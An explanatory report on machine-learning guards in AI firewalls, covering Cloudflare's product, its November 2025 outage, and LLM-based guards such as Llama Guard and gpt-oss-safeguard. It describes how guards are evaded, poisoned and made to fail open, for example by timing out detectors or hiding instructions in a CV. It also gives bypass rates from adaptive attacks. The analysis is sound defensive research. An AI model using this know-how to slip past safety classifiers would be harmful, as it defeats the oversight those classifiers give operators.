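# Machine-learning classifiers in AI firewalls, and the problem of securing the classifier itself

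## Why firewalls now contain language classifiers, and how those classifiers can fail

An AI firewall inspects the prompts sent to a language model, its outputs, or both. It can log them, block them or challenge the sender to prove that a person is typing. Machine-learning models do much of the inspection. Here, "guard" means any such model, whatever its design, and "guarded model" means the language model it protects. Developers turned to guards because people can phrase an attack in endless ways, and lists of forbidden phrases cannot keep up. Guards create a problem of their own because they are trained on examples, and attackers write some of the text they classify.

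### From addresses to patterns

A traditional firewall controls traffic between networks or machines that have different levels of security. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes rules about addresses, protocols and applications, and advises blocking everything the rules do not expressly permit. This works because an organisation can list the connections it needs. But by 2009 attacks had moved into the content of the traffic, such as the requests a browser sends to a website. A newer product, the web application firewall, sits in front of the web server and inspects those requests.

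The firewall needs patterns to look for, and the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of them. According to OWASP CRS's *FAQs*, the rules match strings and regular expressions (a notation for patterns of characters) typical of common attacks. In one such attack, SQL injection, the attacker types commands in the database language SQL into, say, a search box, and a badly built site runs them. An administrator picks one of four "paranoia levels". Each level switches on more rules and is more likely to block legitimate requests. At the fourth, the administrator can expect a very high number of false alarms to clear up before the site goes live.

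Rule writers struggle even with SQL, a formal language with a fixed grammar. Michela (2025), in *False Negatives, False Positives*, describes a report of thousands of requests that carried SQL fragments past the rules. A colleague on the CRS project extended four rules to cover the field containing the fragments, which raised coverage to 82% but also flagged harmless requests. The team decided against the change, partly because the fragments looked like garbage that would not have harmed a real system.

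Web developers have a better remedy than pattern matching. A parameterised query sends the database the command and the user's input separately, so the input can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no equivalent. The model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text as one sequence, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. A filter could block that line's wording, but the candidate could reword it in endless ways.

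Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the fixed patterns of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, against 8,276 attacks from three public collections that were not used to write the patterns. The patterns caught 63% of the attacks. They caught an average of about 92% of attacks that openly order the model to drop its instructions, but about 37% of subtler attacks, where the planted instruction looks like an ordinary request.

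Pattern matching remains in use because it takes little compute. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for planted instructions, a scale at which learned detectors require too much compute. The search needed 3,963 distinct phrases and a manual check of every match.

### What an AI firewall has to read

The user's message is only one part of the traffic. The developer supplies a system prompt, which contains the application's standing instructions. Many applications also fetch documents relevant to the user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A model with tools can issue tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something such as search a mailbox, and the results come back as more text for the model to read. The model's output is also part of the traffic. In Munirathinam's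 threat model, the attacker controls at least one input other than the system prompt: the user's message, a retrieved source, an email, or a tool's response.

Prompt injection is text written to make a language model depart from what its developer or user asked for. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on learned systems, attributes it to combining untrusted text with a prompt written by a more trusted party. It calls the injection indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the model will read, as the candidate did with the CV. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text from third parties, meaning people other than the user.

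A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection. A guard can recognize a jailbreak by its subject, because the prompt seeks forbidden content. An injected instruction may concern an ordinary task, such as forwarding an invoice, and be an attack because of who wrote it and where it appeared.

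### Four kinds of guard

One kind of guard is the small text classifier, a model that takes a passage and returns a score or label. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for instance, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

A second design is a full language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard are examples. They often have seven or eight billion parameters and can screen both prompts and responses.

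A developer can also skip the special training and instruct a general model to judge whether a text is an attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that filters built on large language models detect nuances of meaning but require extra model calls, so several groups went back to smaller classifiers.

The fourth kind, a probe, is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, attached a 12.6-million-parameter probe to an eight-billion-parameter model. The probe ran in under a millisecond, while the separate guards in a comparison they cite took between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn.

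### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A guard usually outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which that score triggers an action. In Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, for example, customers write the firewall rules that turn detection results into blocks or challenges. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the guard flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful traffic that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives.

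Because attacks are rare in most traffic, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks, a guard that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts will raise 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones each day, so under 2% of its alarms are real.

Catching more attacks would barely help. Even if the guard caught all 100, less than 2% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would help more. False alarms would drop to about 500, so 95 of 595 alarms, or about 16%, would be real. This assumes that the guard still catches 95% of attacks, but simply raising the threshold would normally make it miss more attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the guard could flag no more than about one harmless prompt in 10,500.

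Measured rates are mostly well above that. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. At 0.1%, the service in the example would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 real ones. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), though more than half of those prompts came from a collection meant to provoke wrongful refusals. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guards, identifies PolyGuard-8B as low on both types of error for prompts, but PolyGuard-8B still missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones.

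These rates cannot be used to rank the guards because they come from different sets of prompts, and none of the sets is a sample of ordinary traffic. A guard can also have a very low false positive rate because it rarely rejects anything. Two other detectors in *HE-Guardrail* rejected only one and three of the harmless prompts, which the paper attributes to permissive rules rather than better judgement.

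Researchers often summarise a guard's performance with AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate across all thresholds. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internals, concludes that this figure does not indicate protection at the low false positive rates that public services require. It recommends setting a strict limit on false positives, checking on realistic harmless traffic that the guard stays within it, and then counting how many attacks of each family the guard still catches.

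The harm from a false alarm depends on what the firewall does with a flagged prompt. If it only logs the prompt, 5,000 false alarms are a nuisance for the analyst who reads the log, but if it blocks the prompt, they mean that one user request in every 200 fails needlessly.

### The guard as a target

The errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. The classifier is itself a learned model that reads the attacker's text, so a variant of the wording that misleads the protected model may also mislead the classifier. Putting a second classifier in front of the first does not remove the problem, because the second is also a learned model reading text from the same attacker.

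*SoK* (2025), a survey and test of jailbreak guards, raised this worry about guards built on language models and tested them with 203 injection samples. The samples did not break the guards' basic operation, but this is mildly reassuring at best, because they came from a fixed public list and were not written for those guards. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Munirathinam cites a 2025 evaluation of eight published defences against indirect injection, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one.

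Layering detectors gives some protection. When Munirathinam aimed attacks at a single prompt-shield detector, the number it caught fell from 20 out of 20 to zero, but the full set of 34 detectors still stopped all 20. With the learned classifier switched off, the remaining detectors stopped 14. However, those attacks targeted only one detector, and an attacker who has read the published code could target the whole set.

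Probes may not escape the problem, because an attacker's text helps produce the activations they classify. Khatri and colleagues argue that an outside attacker cannot reach those activations, but such an attacker can still influence them without being able to read them. The probe's best result, 99% on a measure that combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, came from plainly worded requests. The test excluded the disguised requests in the same dataset, and the paper lists robustness to attack as future work.

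*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learned detectors into named categories. The scheme was meant for network intrusion detectors and spam filters, but it applies directly to AI firewalls. It first separates attacks by whether they influence training. A causative attack, now commonly called poisoning, changes the model by influencing the data it learns from. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model. Exploratory attacks include evasion, in which an attacker shapes input so that the unchanged classifier misjudges it.

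The second distinction concerns the damage. An integrity attack gets harmful traffic accepted as harmless. An availability attack causes so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes effectively unusable, and for a firewall this chiefly means keeping good traffic out. Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases, here with a guard as the victim:

| | Bad traffic gets in (integrity) | Good traffic stays out (availability) |
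|---|---|---|
| **Attack on the trained guard** (exploratory) | The attacker words an injection so that it scores below the threshold | The attacker finds text that the guard wrongly flags and plants it where ordinary users' requests will pick it up |
| **Attack on its training** (causative) | The attacker slips in examples that teach the guard to pass one type of attack | The attacker corrupts the examples until the guard flags ordinary requests |

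Barreno and colleagues add a third axis, which runs from targeted attacks, where the attacker needs the classifier to misjudge one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, where any error will do.

Barreno and colleagues point out that an administrator may have to switch off a detector that rejects too much legitimate traffic, which then lets the bad traffic in as well. If an overloaded classifier doesn't answer in time, the operator must either fail open, which lets the traffic through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it and locks out users.

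Even a correct refusal gives an attacker information. Barreno and colleagues note that if a system replies "Request denied", an attacker can send many variations and learn which ones pass. Keeping the classifier's design secret is a weak defense, and they assume, as is standard practice, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

Spam filters had the same problem two decades ago. In 2004 and 2005, researchers showed that spammers could use a filter's own verdicts to find messages it would accept, and later researchers corrupted the mail that filters learned from. One group had already modelled the contest as a game in which the filter loses points for each feature of a message it measures and the spammer loses points for each feature he changes. If both sides had full information, and under some further assumptions, the group could compute the filter's best strategy. Barreno and colleagues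 still listed as an open question whether a system that keeps retraining can avoid an arms race.

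## Cloudflare's AI firewall: classifiers in the network path

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, and by its own estimate it handles traffic for about a fifth of the web. A visitor's request first reaches a nearby Cloudflare data centre, which inspects it and forwards it to the website's server, an arrangement called a reverse proxy. Because every request already passes through Cloudflare, the site's owner can add a firewall there without rewriting the application.

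Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps puts classifiers in the network path. Cloudflare opened the product to testers in March 2025 as Firewall for AI, with a detector for personal data. It added a detector for unsafe topics that August, and by the general release in March 2026 the product also scored prompts for injection. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* argues that "AI models must be secured by other LLMs" because regular expressions cannot catch prompt injection, but it does not discuss what secures those other LLMs.

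### Finding the language model

When a customer asks a shop's support chatbot about a late parcel, the browser sends the question to one of the site's endpoints, which are addresses that accept requests from software. A large site has many endpoints, and its security staff often don't know which of them lead to a language model. Cloudflare's detectors run only on endpoints labeled "cf-llm", so Cloudflare first has to find the endpoints that lead to a model.

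Endpoint addresses were little help in identifying language models. In its beta announcement, Cloudflare (2025) reported searching its logs for the address pattern that OpenAI and other providers use for chat and finding only a few matches. Timing worked better, because language models produce text slowly. Most of the language-model endpoints it had identified took more than a second to respond, while most other endpoints took less. The effective bitrate, which is the size of a response divided by the time it took, was below 4 kilobytes per second for 80% of the language-model endpoints.

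About 3% of all responses on the network also matched, which the engineers thought was far too many to all come from language models. The false matches included device health checks and generators of QR codes and invoices. Invoices come from a template and hardly vary in length, while answers in a conversation vary a lot, so the engineers removed endpoints with uniform response sizes, along with the known false patterns. About 30,000 endpoints remained.

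This search is also a classifier, so it can produce both false positives and false negatives. If 80% of the identified endpoints ran below the bitrate cutoff, bitrate alone would have missed the other 20%. Discovery also needs enough valid traffic, according to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), so a newly launched chatbot may go unlabelled, and therefore unscanned, for a while.

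### From request to verdict

The shopper's question arrives in a block of JSON, a text format that gives each value a named field, and may sit next to an order number, a name and a session code. To find the question, Cloudflare's software looks for the fields that the major providers use. In OpenAI's chat format, for instance, it takes the content of every entry in a list called "messages".

If the software recognises no known format, it scans the whole request body. Cloudflare concedes that this can cause false positives. For example, a customer's name in a neighbouring field may trigger the personal-data detector even though the name never reaches the model. In March 2026 the company was planning to let customers specify where the prompt is. The software does not scan requests in formats other than JSON, according to Cloudflare's overview of August 2026.

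A small program on Cloudflare's network then sends the prompt to all the detectors at once, so the total wait is the time the slowest one takes. Cloudflare can add another detector without lengthening the wait, as long as the new one isn't slower than the rest.

The 2025 beta detected personal data using Presidio, an open-source framework, with a model that recognises names, phone numbers and similar items from their context. Regular expressions are good at finding a full card number but fail on a sentence in which a traveller mentions the bank that issued a card and its last four digits.

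Cloudflare chose Meta's Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe topics. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that Cloudflare made this choice because keyword lists ignore context and older statistical topic models did not properly account for word order. Llama Guard 3 labels a prompt safe or unsafe and names a category, and the firewall used its 13 default categories. Radwan and Deschamps warn that the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date, so it may misjudge prompts about elections or defamation that depend on later events.

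It is unclear whether Llama Guard 3 still does this job. The August 2026 overview names no models, and the reference architecture mentions only language models "specific to the threat being detected". Neither identifies the model behind the injection score. The November 2026 entry for AI Security for Apps in Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a configuration change that lets customers manage the detectors and their own custom topics with Terraform, a tool that keeps such settings in files.

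The detectors attach their results to the request as fields, and Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists eight. They record whether the request contains a prompt, whether the prompt contains personal data or an unsafe topic, and which categories were found. They also record how likely an injection is, roughly how many tokens the prompt has, and how relevant it is to any topic the customer has defined. A shop could define "competitors" as a topic and log questions about rival shops.

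Cloudflare doesn't use these fields to block anything until the shop writes a rule, such as one that blocks chatbot requests whose injection score is below 20. If a request matches the rule, Cloudflare stops it at its data centre. The question about the parcel shouldn't match any rule, so it goes on to the shop's server and then to the model.

### Setting the threshold

The injection score runs from 1 to 99, and low scores are the suspicious ones. A rule with a higher cutoff is therefore stricter, the reverse of the more usual convention. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes scores of 1 to 19 as a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 as moderate and 50 to 99 as low. It suggests three cutoffs:

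| The rule blocks scores below | Cloudflare's name for it | Effect, according to Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Conservative | Fewer false positives, but may miss subtler attacks |
| 30 | Moderate | A good balance for most applications |
| 50 | Strict | Blocks more potential attacks, and more legitimate prompts with them |

According to Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), the score reflects how closely a prompt resembles an attack, so a score of 10 does not mean a 90% chance of one. Some harmless prompts also resemble attacks, and Cloudflare gives creative writing as an example. On a site where attacks are rare, most prompts scoring below 20 may still be harmless. Injections that look like ordinary requests, which fixed patterns usually missed in Munirathinam's tests, would presumably also be hard to detect with a score based on resemblance.

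Cloudflare advises customers to log prompts before blocking any. The shop starts with a rule that only logs prompts scoring below 40, and its staff read what the rule catches. If they find legitimate questions, they lower the cutoff to, say, 25. If attacks are getting through, they raise it to perhaps 50. They change the action from "log" to "block" only once they trust the result.

Staff need a separate log mode to read the prompts, because production mode does not store them. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* describes a ready-made set of three rules, one each for personal data, unsafe topics and injection. When a rule fires, Cloudflare encrypts and saves the full request, and the customer holds the decryption key.

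This procedure is much better at finding false alarms than misses. The log contains the prompts that a rule flagged, so someone reading it can spot a legitimate question. An attack that scored 80 triggers no injection rule, and its text normally isn't logged. The shop would have to find such misses another way, perhaps through a customer's complaint about a strange answer or by sending its own test attacks.

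Cloudflare also recommends combining the injection score with other signals. One of its example rules blocks a request only if the injection score is below 30 and the bot score is below 20, which suggests an automated sender. Requiring both conditions reduces false positives but lets through an attacker who types the injection by hand. Another example rule challenges the sender of a suspicious prompt instead of blocking the request, which adds friction but can also let a human attacker through.

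### One policy, little context

Guarding at the network level is attractive mainly because a company can write one policy for all its models. Radwan and Deschamps give the example of a financial firm that wants every chatbot to refuse questions unrelated to finance. The rule still applies if a team switches to another provider's model or launches a new chatbot without telling the security staff. The firewall also has information that a guard inside the application usually lacks. Cloudflare points out that an injection attempt is more significant when it comes from a source that has been probing the login page and is rotating through a botnet.

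However, the firewall has little information about the application. The shop's server may have records showing that the customer is logged in, that her parcel is late and that the chatbot can issue refunds only up to a set amount, but the request may include none of this. Custom topics let the shop describe some of its own policy, but they classify what a prompt is about, and a refund request has the same topic whether or not the customer is entitled to a refund.

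The detectors receive only the part of the conversation that the application sends. Some applications send the whole history in the "messages" list with each new message. Others keep the history on their own servers and send only the latest message, so the detectors would receive an attack spread over several harmless-looking messages one piece at a time.

Indirect injection is a larger gap. The proxy usually sits in front of the shop's application, which assembles the final prompt after the request has passed through. If the application adds a product review containing a planted instruction, or the result of a tool call, that text reaches the model without having been part of the incoming request.

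The detectors don't cover the model's answers either. Radwan and Deschamps called response handling "a major part of our roadmap" in August 2025, but all eight fields in the current documentation concern prompts. If customers need to see responses, Cloudflare refers them to AI Gateway, a separate product that passes an application's calls to a model. The gateway's logs can include prompts, responses and actions taken to prevent data loss, according to Cloudflare's *Logging* (updated in November 2026).

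Other parts of the firewall run some checks on responses. An older feature uses regular expressions to search them for sensitive data. In October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that its general web firewall can compare a request with its response, which helps it find successful break-ins and exposed data. That could catch a chatbot leaking card numbers, but it doesn't judge whether an answer is harmful.

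### When a detector gives no answer

Radwan and Deschamps call Llama Guard 3 "a rather large model", and a shopper will not wait long for it to finish. The 2025 design therefore allowed each analysis two seconds, after which the firewall proceeded with whatever detections had finished.

Suppose the personal-data detector replies within the time limit but Llama Guard does not. The request then carries a result for personal data but none for unsafe topics, so a rule that blocks prompts when an unsafe topic has been detected lets the prompt through. Radwan and Deschamps present the limit as a guarantee about speed, but with rules like this one it is also a decision to let each detector fail open separately.

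The injection score works similarly. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a value of 100 means the request was not scored. A rule that blocks scores below 20 does not match 100, so an unscored prompt goes through. A shop that wanted to block unscored prompts could add a second rule for the value 100 on its chatbot's address, but that rule would shut out every customer whenever the detector could not score prompts. None of the documented examples includes such a rule.

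Whether the firewall should fail open or closed depends mostly on what the model can do. If a shop's chatbot only quotes delivery times, an unchecked prompt can do little harm, while an outage would annoy customers. If it can issue refunds or change accounts, a few minutes of refusals may do less harm than one successful injection. Failing open also means that an attacker who can slow the detector down doesn't have to deceive it. Radwan and Deschamps report load tests with prompts of many sizes, and the system starts more copies of the model as traffic grows, but they do not report how often prompts reached the limit.

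### The outage of 18 November 2025

The failure of a different Cloudflare classifier showed the drawbacks of the other choice. Bot Management uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that each request came from a program, and websites use the scores to block unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, a fault in this system disrupted websites around the world for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) explained in a post-mortem published the same day that no attacker was involved.

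The bot model depends on a "feature file", which lists the request traits that the model takes as input. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see some previously hidden underlying tables. The query looked up columns by table name without specifying a database, so it now returned the same columns twice and filled the file with duplicates.

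The model normally used about 60 features. To save time, the traffic software reserved memory for them in advance, with a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the code that loaded it did not handle the error, so the software crashed.

Visitors to customers' websites first saw errors at 11:28. On websites using the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, any request that needed the bot model got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people, while those that did not use it were unaffected.

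The software supplies that zero, like the 100 that stands for a missing injection score, when the classifier has produced no usable answer. A rule that blocks every score below 20 will therefore fail closed when the default is zero, blocking every request that receives it, and fail open when the default is 100. A customer who writes such a rule may not know they are making that choice.

The engineers took a while to find the cause because the failure looked like an attack. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database, so each five-minute run might produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. At 14:24 the engineers stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had put an earlier, correct file in place. The last services recovered at 17:06.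 Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing a repeat, puts the length of the failure at about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the post-mortem's timeline.

Outside monitoring by ThousandEyes (2025), a service owned by Cisco, supports the main points. It recorded server errors that occurred when the bot-management feature tried to evaluate requests. It lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services.

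Many customers could not switch the bot rules off because the outage had also disabled Cloudflare's test for human visitors, which the login page for its dashboard uses. A website could try to avoid the fault by routing its traffic around Cloudflare, but it then lost the firewall's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations to ask themselves afterwards, including what emergency routing changes they had made and who had approved them.

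A second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were enlarging the part of each request that the firewall inspects, to protect customers from a serious flaw in the web framework React. They switched off an internal testing tool that could not handle the larger size, which exposed an old bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the episode as a trade-off between security and reliability, because changing a system quickly to block a vulnerability also risks breaking it.

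One of Cloudflare's repairs was to slow down changes. In November and December, a new configuration had reached the whole network within seconds. Most internal changes now go to a small share of traffic first and are automatically reversed if errors rise. This is in some tension with the speed Cloudflare sells, since in June 2026 it was still advertising that a new firewall detection reaches its entire network in under 30 seconds.

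Cloudflare also promised in its post-mortem to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input. By spring 2026 it had adopted a policy it calls "fail stale," under which software that cannot read a new file keeps using the last good one. If there is no good file, the bot system fails open and traffic continues without it. For other systems, engineers decided case by case whether reduced protection was better than no service.

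After a bad update, failing stale is clearly better than failing open or closed, since yesterday's bot model is nearly as good as today's. But failing stale doesn't help when a detector times out on a new prompt, because there is no earlier verdict to reuse. The firewall must still fail open or closed in that case.

The November outage was an accident, but *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) found that attackers can exploit false positives in guards to block legitimate users' requests.

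### What outsiders have measured

Most of what is publicly known about AI Security for Apps comes from Cloudflare. Its account of how a request travels is probably reliable, since customers can check much of it against their own traffic. Its performance claims are harder to assess. Cloudflare promises "maximum performance compared to other solutions" in its reference architecture but gives no benchmark, and it gives no data to support its advice that a cutoff of 30 suits most applications. Neither the documentation nor the product page gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for any of the AI detectors, or cites an independent test that does.

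The existing tests cover Cloudflare's ordinary web firewall. SecureIQLab's *2024 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) examined its protection for websites and APIs, mostly with standard web attacks, before the AI detectors existed. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (September 2026) describes an adaptive test, in which the tester changed each request according to what the firewall had just blocked or passed. The test covered six categories of attack and found gaps that Cloudflare considered worth fixing.

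A similar test of the injection detector would be more informative than any of the published claims, particularly if it also measured how many ordinary prompts each cutoff blocks. Until somebody publishes one, a customer's best evidence is a hand-labelled sample of its own traffic that includes prompts the detectors passed.

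## Language models as guards: Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard

In 2025, Cloudflare chose Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe topics. The model belongs to a family of guards that Meta began releasing in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which Meta built from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta's own testers labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses, and Meta trained the model on three quarters of them.

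### How a language model gives a verdict

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the developer has to write a prompt that makes the verdict the next word. Llama Guard does this with a four-part template. The first part tells the model to check either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is a numbered list of categories of unsafe content, each with a description of what it allows and forbids. The third is the conversation. The fourth tells the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories on the second.

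In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard outputs "safe" when the template tells it to classify the user's message, and "unsafe" with the category number for criminal planning when the template tells it to classify the assistant's reply.

A firewall needs a score that it can compare with a threshold, and the software can get one from the first word of the answer. Before a model produces a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a likelier token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard. The software can therefore take the logit of "unsafe" (u) and the logit of "safe" (s), ignore all the others, and compute the relative probability of "unsafe":

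score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

If the two logits are equal, the score is 0.5. If u is higher by 2, the score is about 0.88.

The first Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The list is in the prompt, so a developer can shorten or replace it. In some training examples, Meta deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories in the prompt. With OpenAI's categories and a few examples in the prompt, Llama Guard did slightly better on OpenAI's moderation test set than OpenAI's own moderation service.

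Still, all of Llama Guard's training labels followed Meta's six categories. A rule against fake product reviews, for example, has little in common with any of them. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) classes Llama Guard among "prebaked" safety models, which come with their own definitions of what is unsafe.

### A policy the developer writes

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as two models that anyone can download, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The developer puts a written policy in the system message and the content to judge in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict in the form the policy specifies, such as a 0 or 1, the number of the violated rule, or a short justification.

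OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier has to infer a policy from thousands of examples that people labelled according to it, so changing the policy requires new examples and retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the written policy as input, so the developer can change the policy by editing a document. A gaming forum can write a policy on posts about cheating and apply it the same day, even if it has only a handful of example posts.

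The developer's main task is then to write the policy. OpenAI recommends 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. It also advises developers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually" and to include examples that fall close to the line on either side. A developer can put several policies in one prompt, but each addition slightly reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy in the prompt correctly. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI made it.

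Moderators can use the written reasoning to check which rule the model applied, but it is not fully reliable. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt.

The model has to generate all that reasoning before each verdict, which takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and in some launches safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute. To reduce this load, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out content in a sensitive area such as biology, and sends only that content to the reasoning model. In some cases it runs the check in the background while the user reads the answer, and intervenes if the check finds a problem. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoning model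 is therefore most useful when a rule is new or subtle, or when examples are scarce.

A guard can also follow a written policy without writing out any reasoning. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such guard, a model with three billion parameters. The developer supplies a yes/no question about the content, and the software computes the score from the logits of "yes" and "no" with the formula above. To teach the model to pay attention to the question, the team paired the same text with different questions. For instance, a text about arson might appear once with a question about violence and the label "yes", and again with a question about a neighbouring category and the label "no".

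On a test with categories that differed from those in training, Shieldstral reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of violations caught) of 91.3%, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached 94.1%. Shieldstral's developers built the test and used other language models to write the examples, so the gap could be different on real traffic. If the gap holds, a model almost seven times the size and a long chain of reasoning together raise the score by about three points.

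### Policy and content in one stream

Once the software has filled in the template, the guard receives the policy and a stranger's text as a single sequence of tokens, and it has only that sequence to tell them apart. It may mistake part of the content for part of its task, and then apply the wrong rule or answer the wrong question. David C described this same flaw in the models that guards are supposed to protect, so adding a guard of this kind puts a second model with the flaw in front of the first.

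Llama Guard's developers, Inan and colleagues, acknowledge that it "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks" that change or bypass its intended use. Their paper does not measure how often this happens.

OpenAI did measure something close to it. In one test, the system message told the model not to say a phrase unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make the model say it anyway. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller in 51.2%. The general models OpenAI built them from did better, at 78.0% and 63.9%, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet know why.

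These figures come from ordinary chat, a use that OpenAI advises against, so they are not error rates for classification. The hijacking test is still relevant to the job the model was built for, because a guard's policy sits in the system message and the untrusted content in the user's message. The results were also mixed. The larger safeguard model scored 99.3% at keeping its system prompt secret, against 83.2% for its parent.

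A year later, Kanwat (2026) provided more direct evidence in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, finding ways to make each of five guards classify as safe over 93% of the harmful items it had previously flagged. The five included Shieldstral, a Llama Guard model and gpt-oss-safeguard.

### What the defences change

One defence is to rank instructions by their source. Chat models receive special tokens that mark where the system message ends and the user's message begins. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on conflicting messages, teaching it to follow the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's. More training of this kind can help. In a separate experiment, OpenAI used it to raise the score of GPT-5 Mini, a small general model, on conflicts between system and user messages from 0.84 to 0.95. However, the ranking only determines which of two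 conflicting instructions the model should follow, and a guard can misread its task without detecting a conflict. Kanwat's list includes gpt-oss-safeguard despite its role boundary.

Developers can also wrap the content in reserved tokens, which an attacker cannot type because the software never produces them from incoming text. Parameterised queries also aim to keep data separate from commands, but a database engine enforces that separation, whereas a language model has to learn what the tokens mean. When Kanwat added such tokens to Shieldstral without further training, attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% before.

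Training made far more difference. Kanwat trained the guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part, so that harmless material around a harmful request would not lower the score. In two training runs, the attack success rate fell to 0.8% and 1.6% on kinds of attack not included in the training, and the guard's accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed.

The trained guard did much worse in an adaptive test, where a search that used the guard's score as feedback got past it on 47 of 50 items. The search succeeded on 34 items when the reserved tokens were added, which suggests that the tokens help once a model has learned to use them, although this result comes from one training run and 50 items. On 26 of the 47 items, the search also found plain evasions that did not confuse the guard about its task, so even a perfect separation of policy and content would presumably not have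 stopped them.

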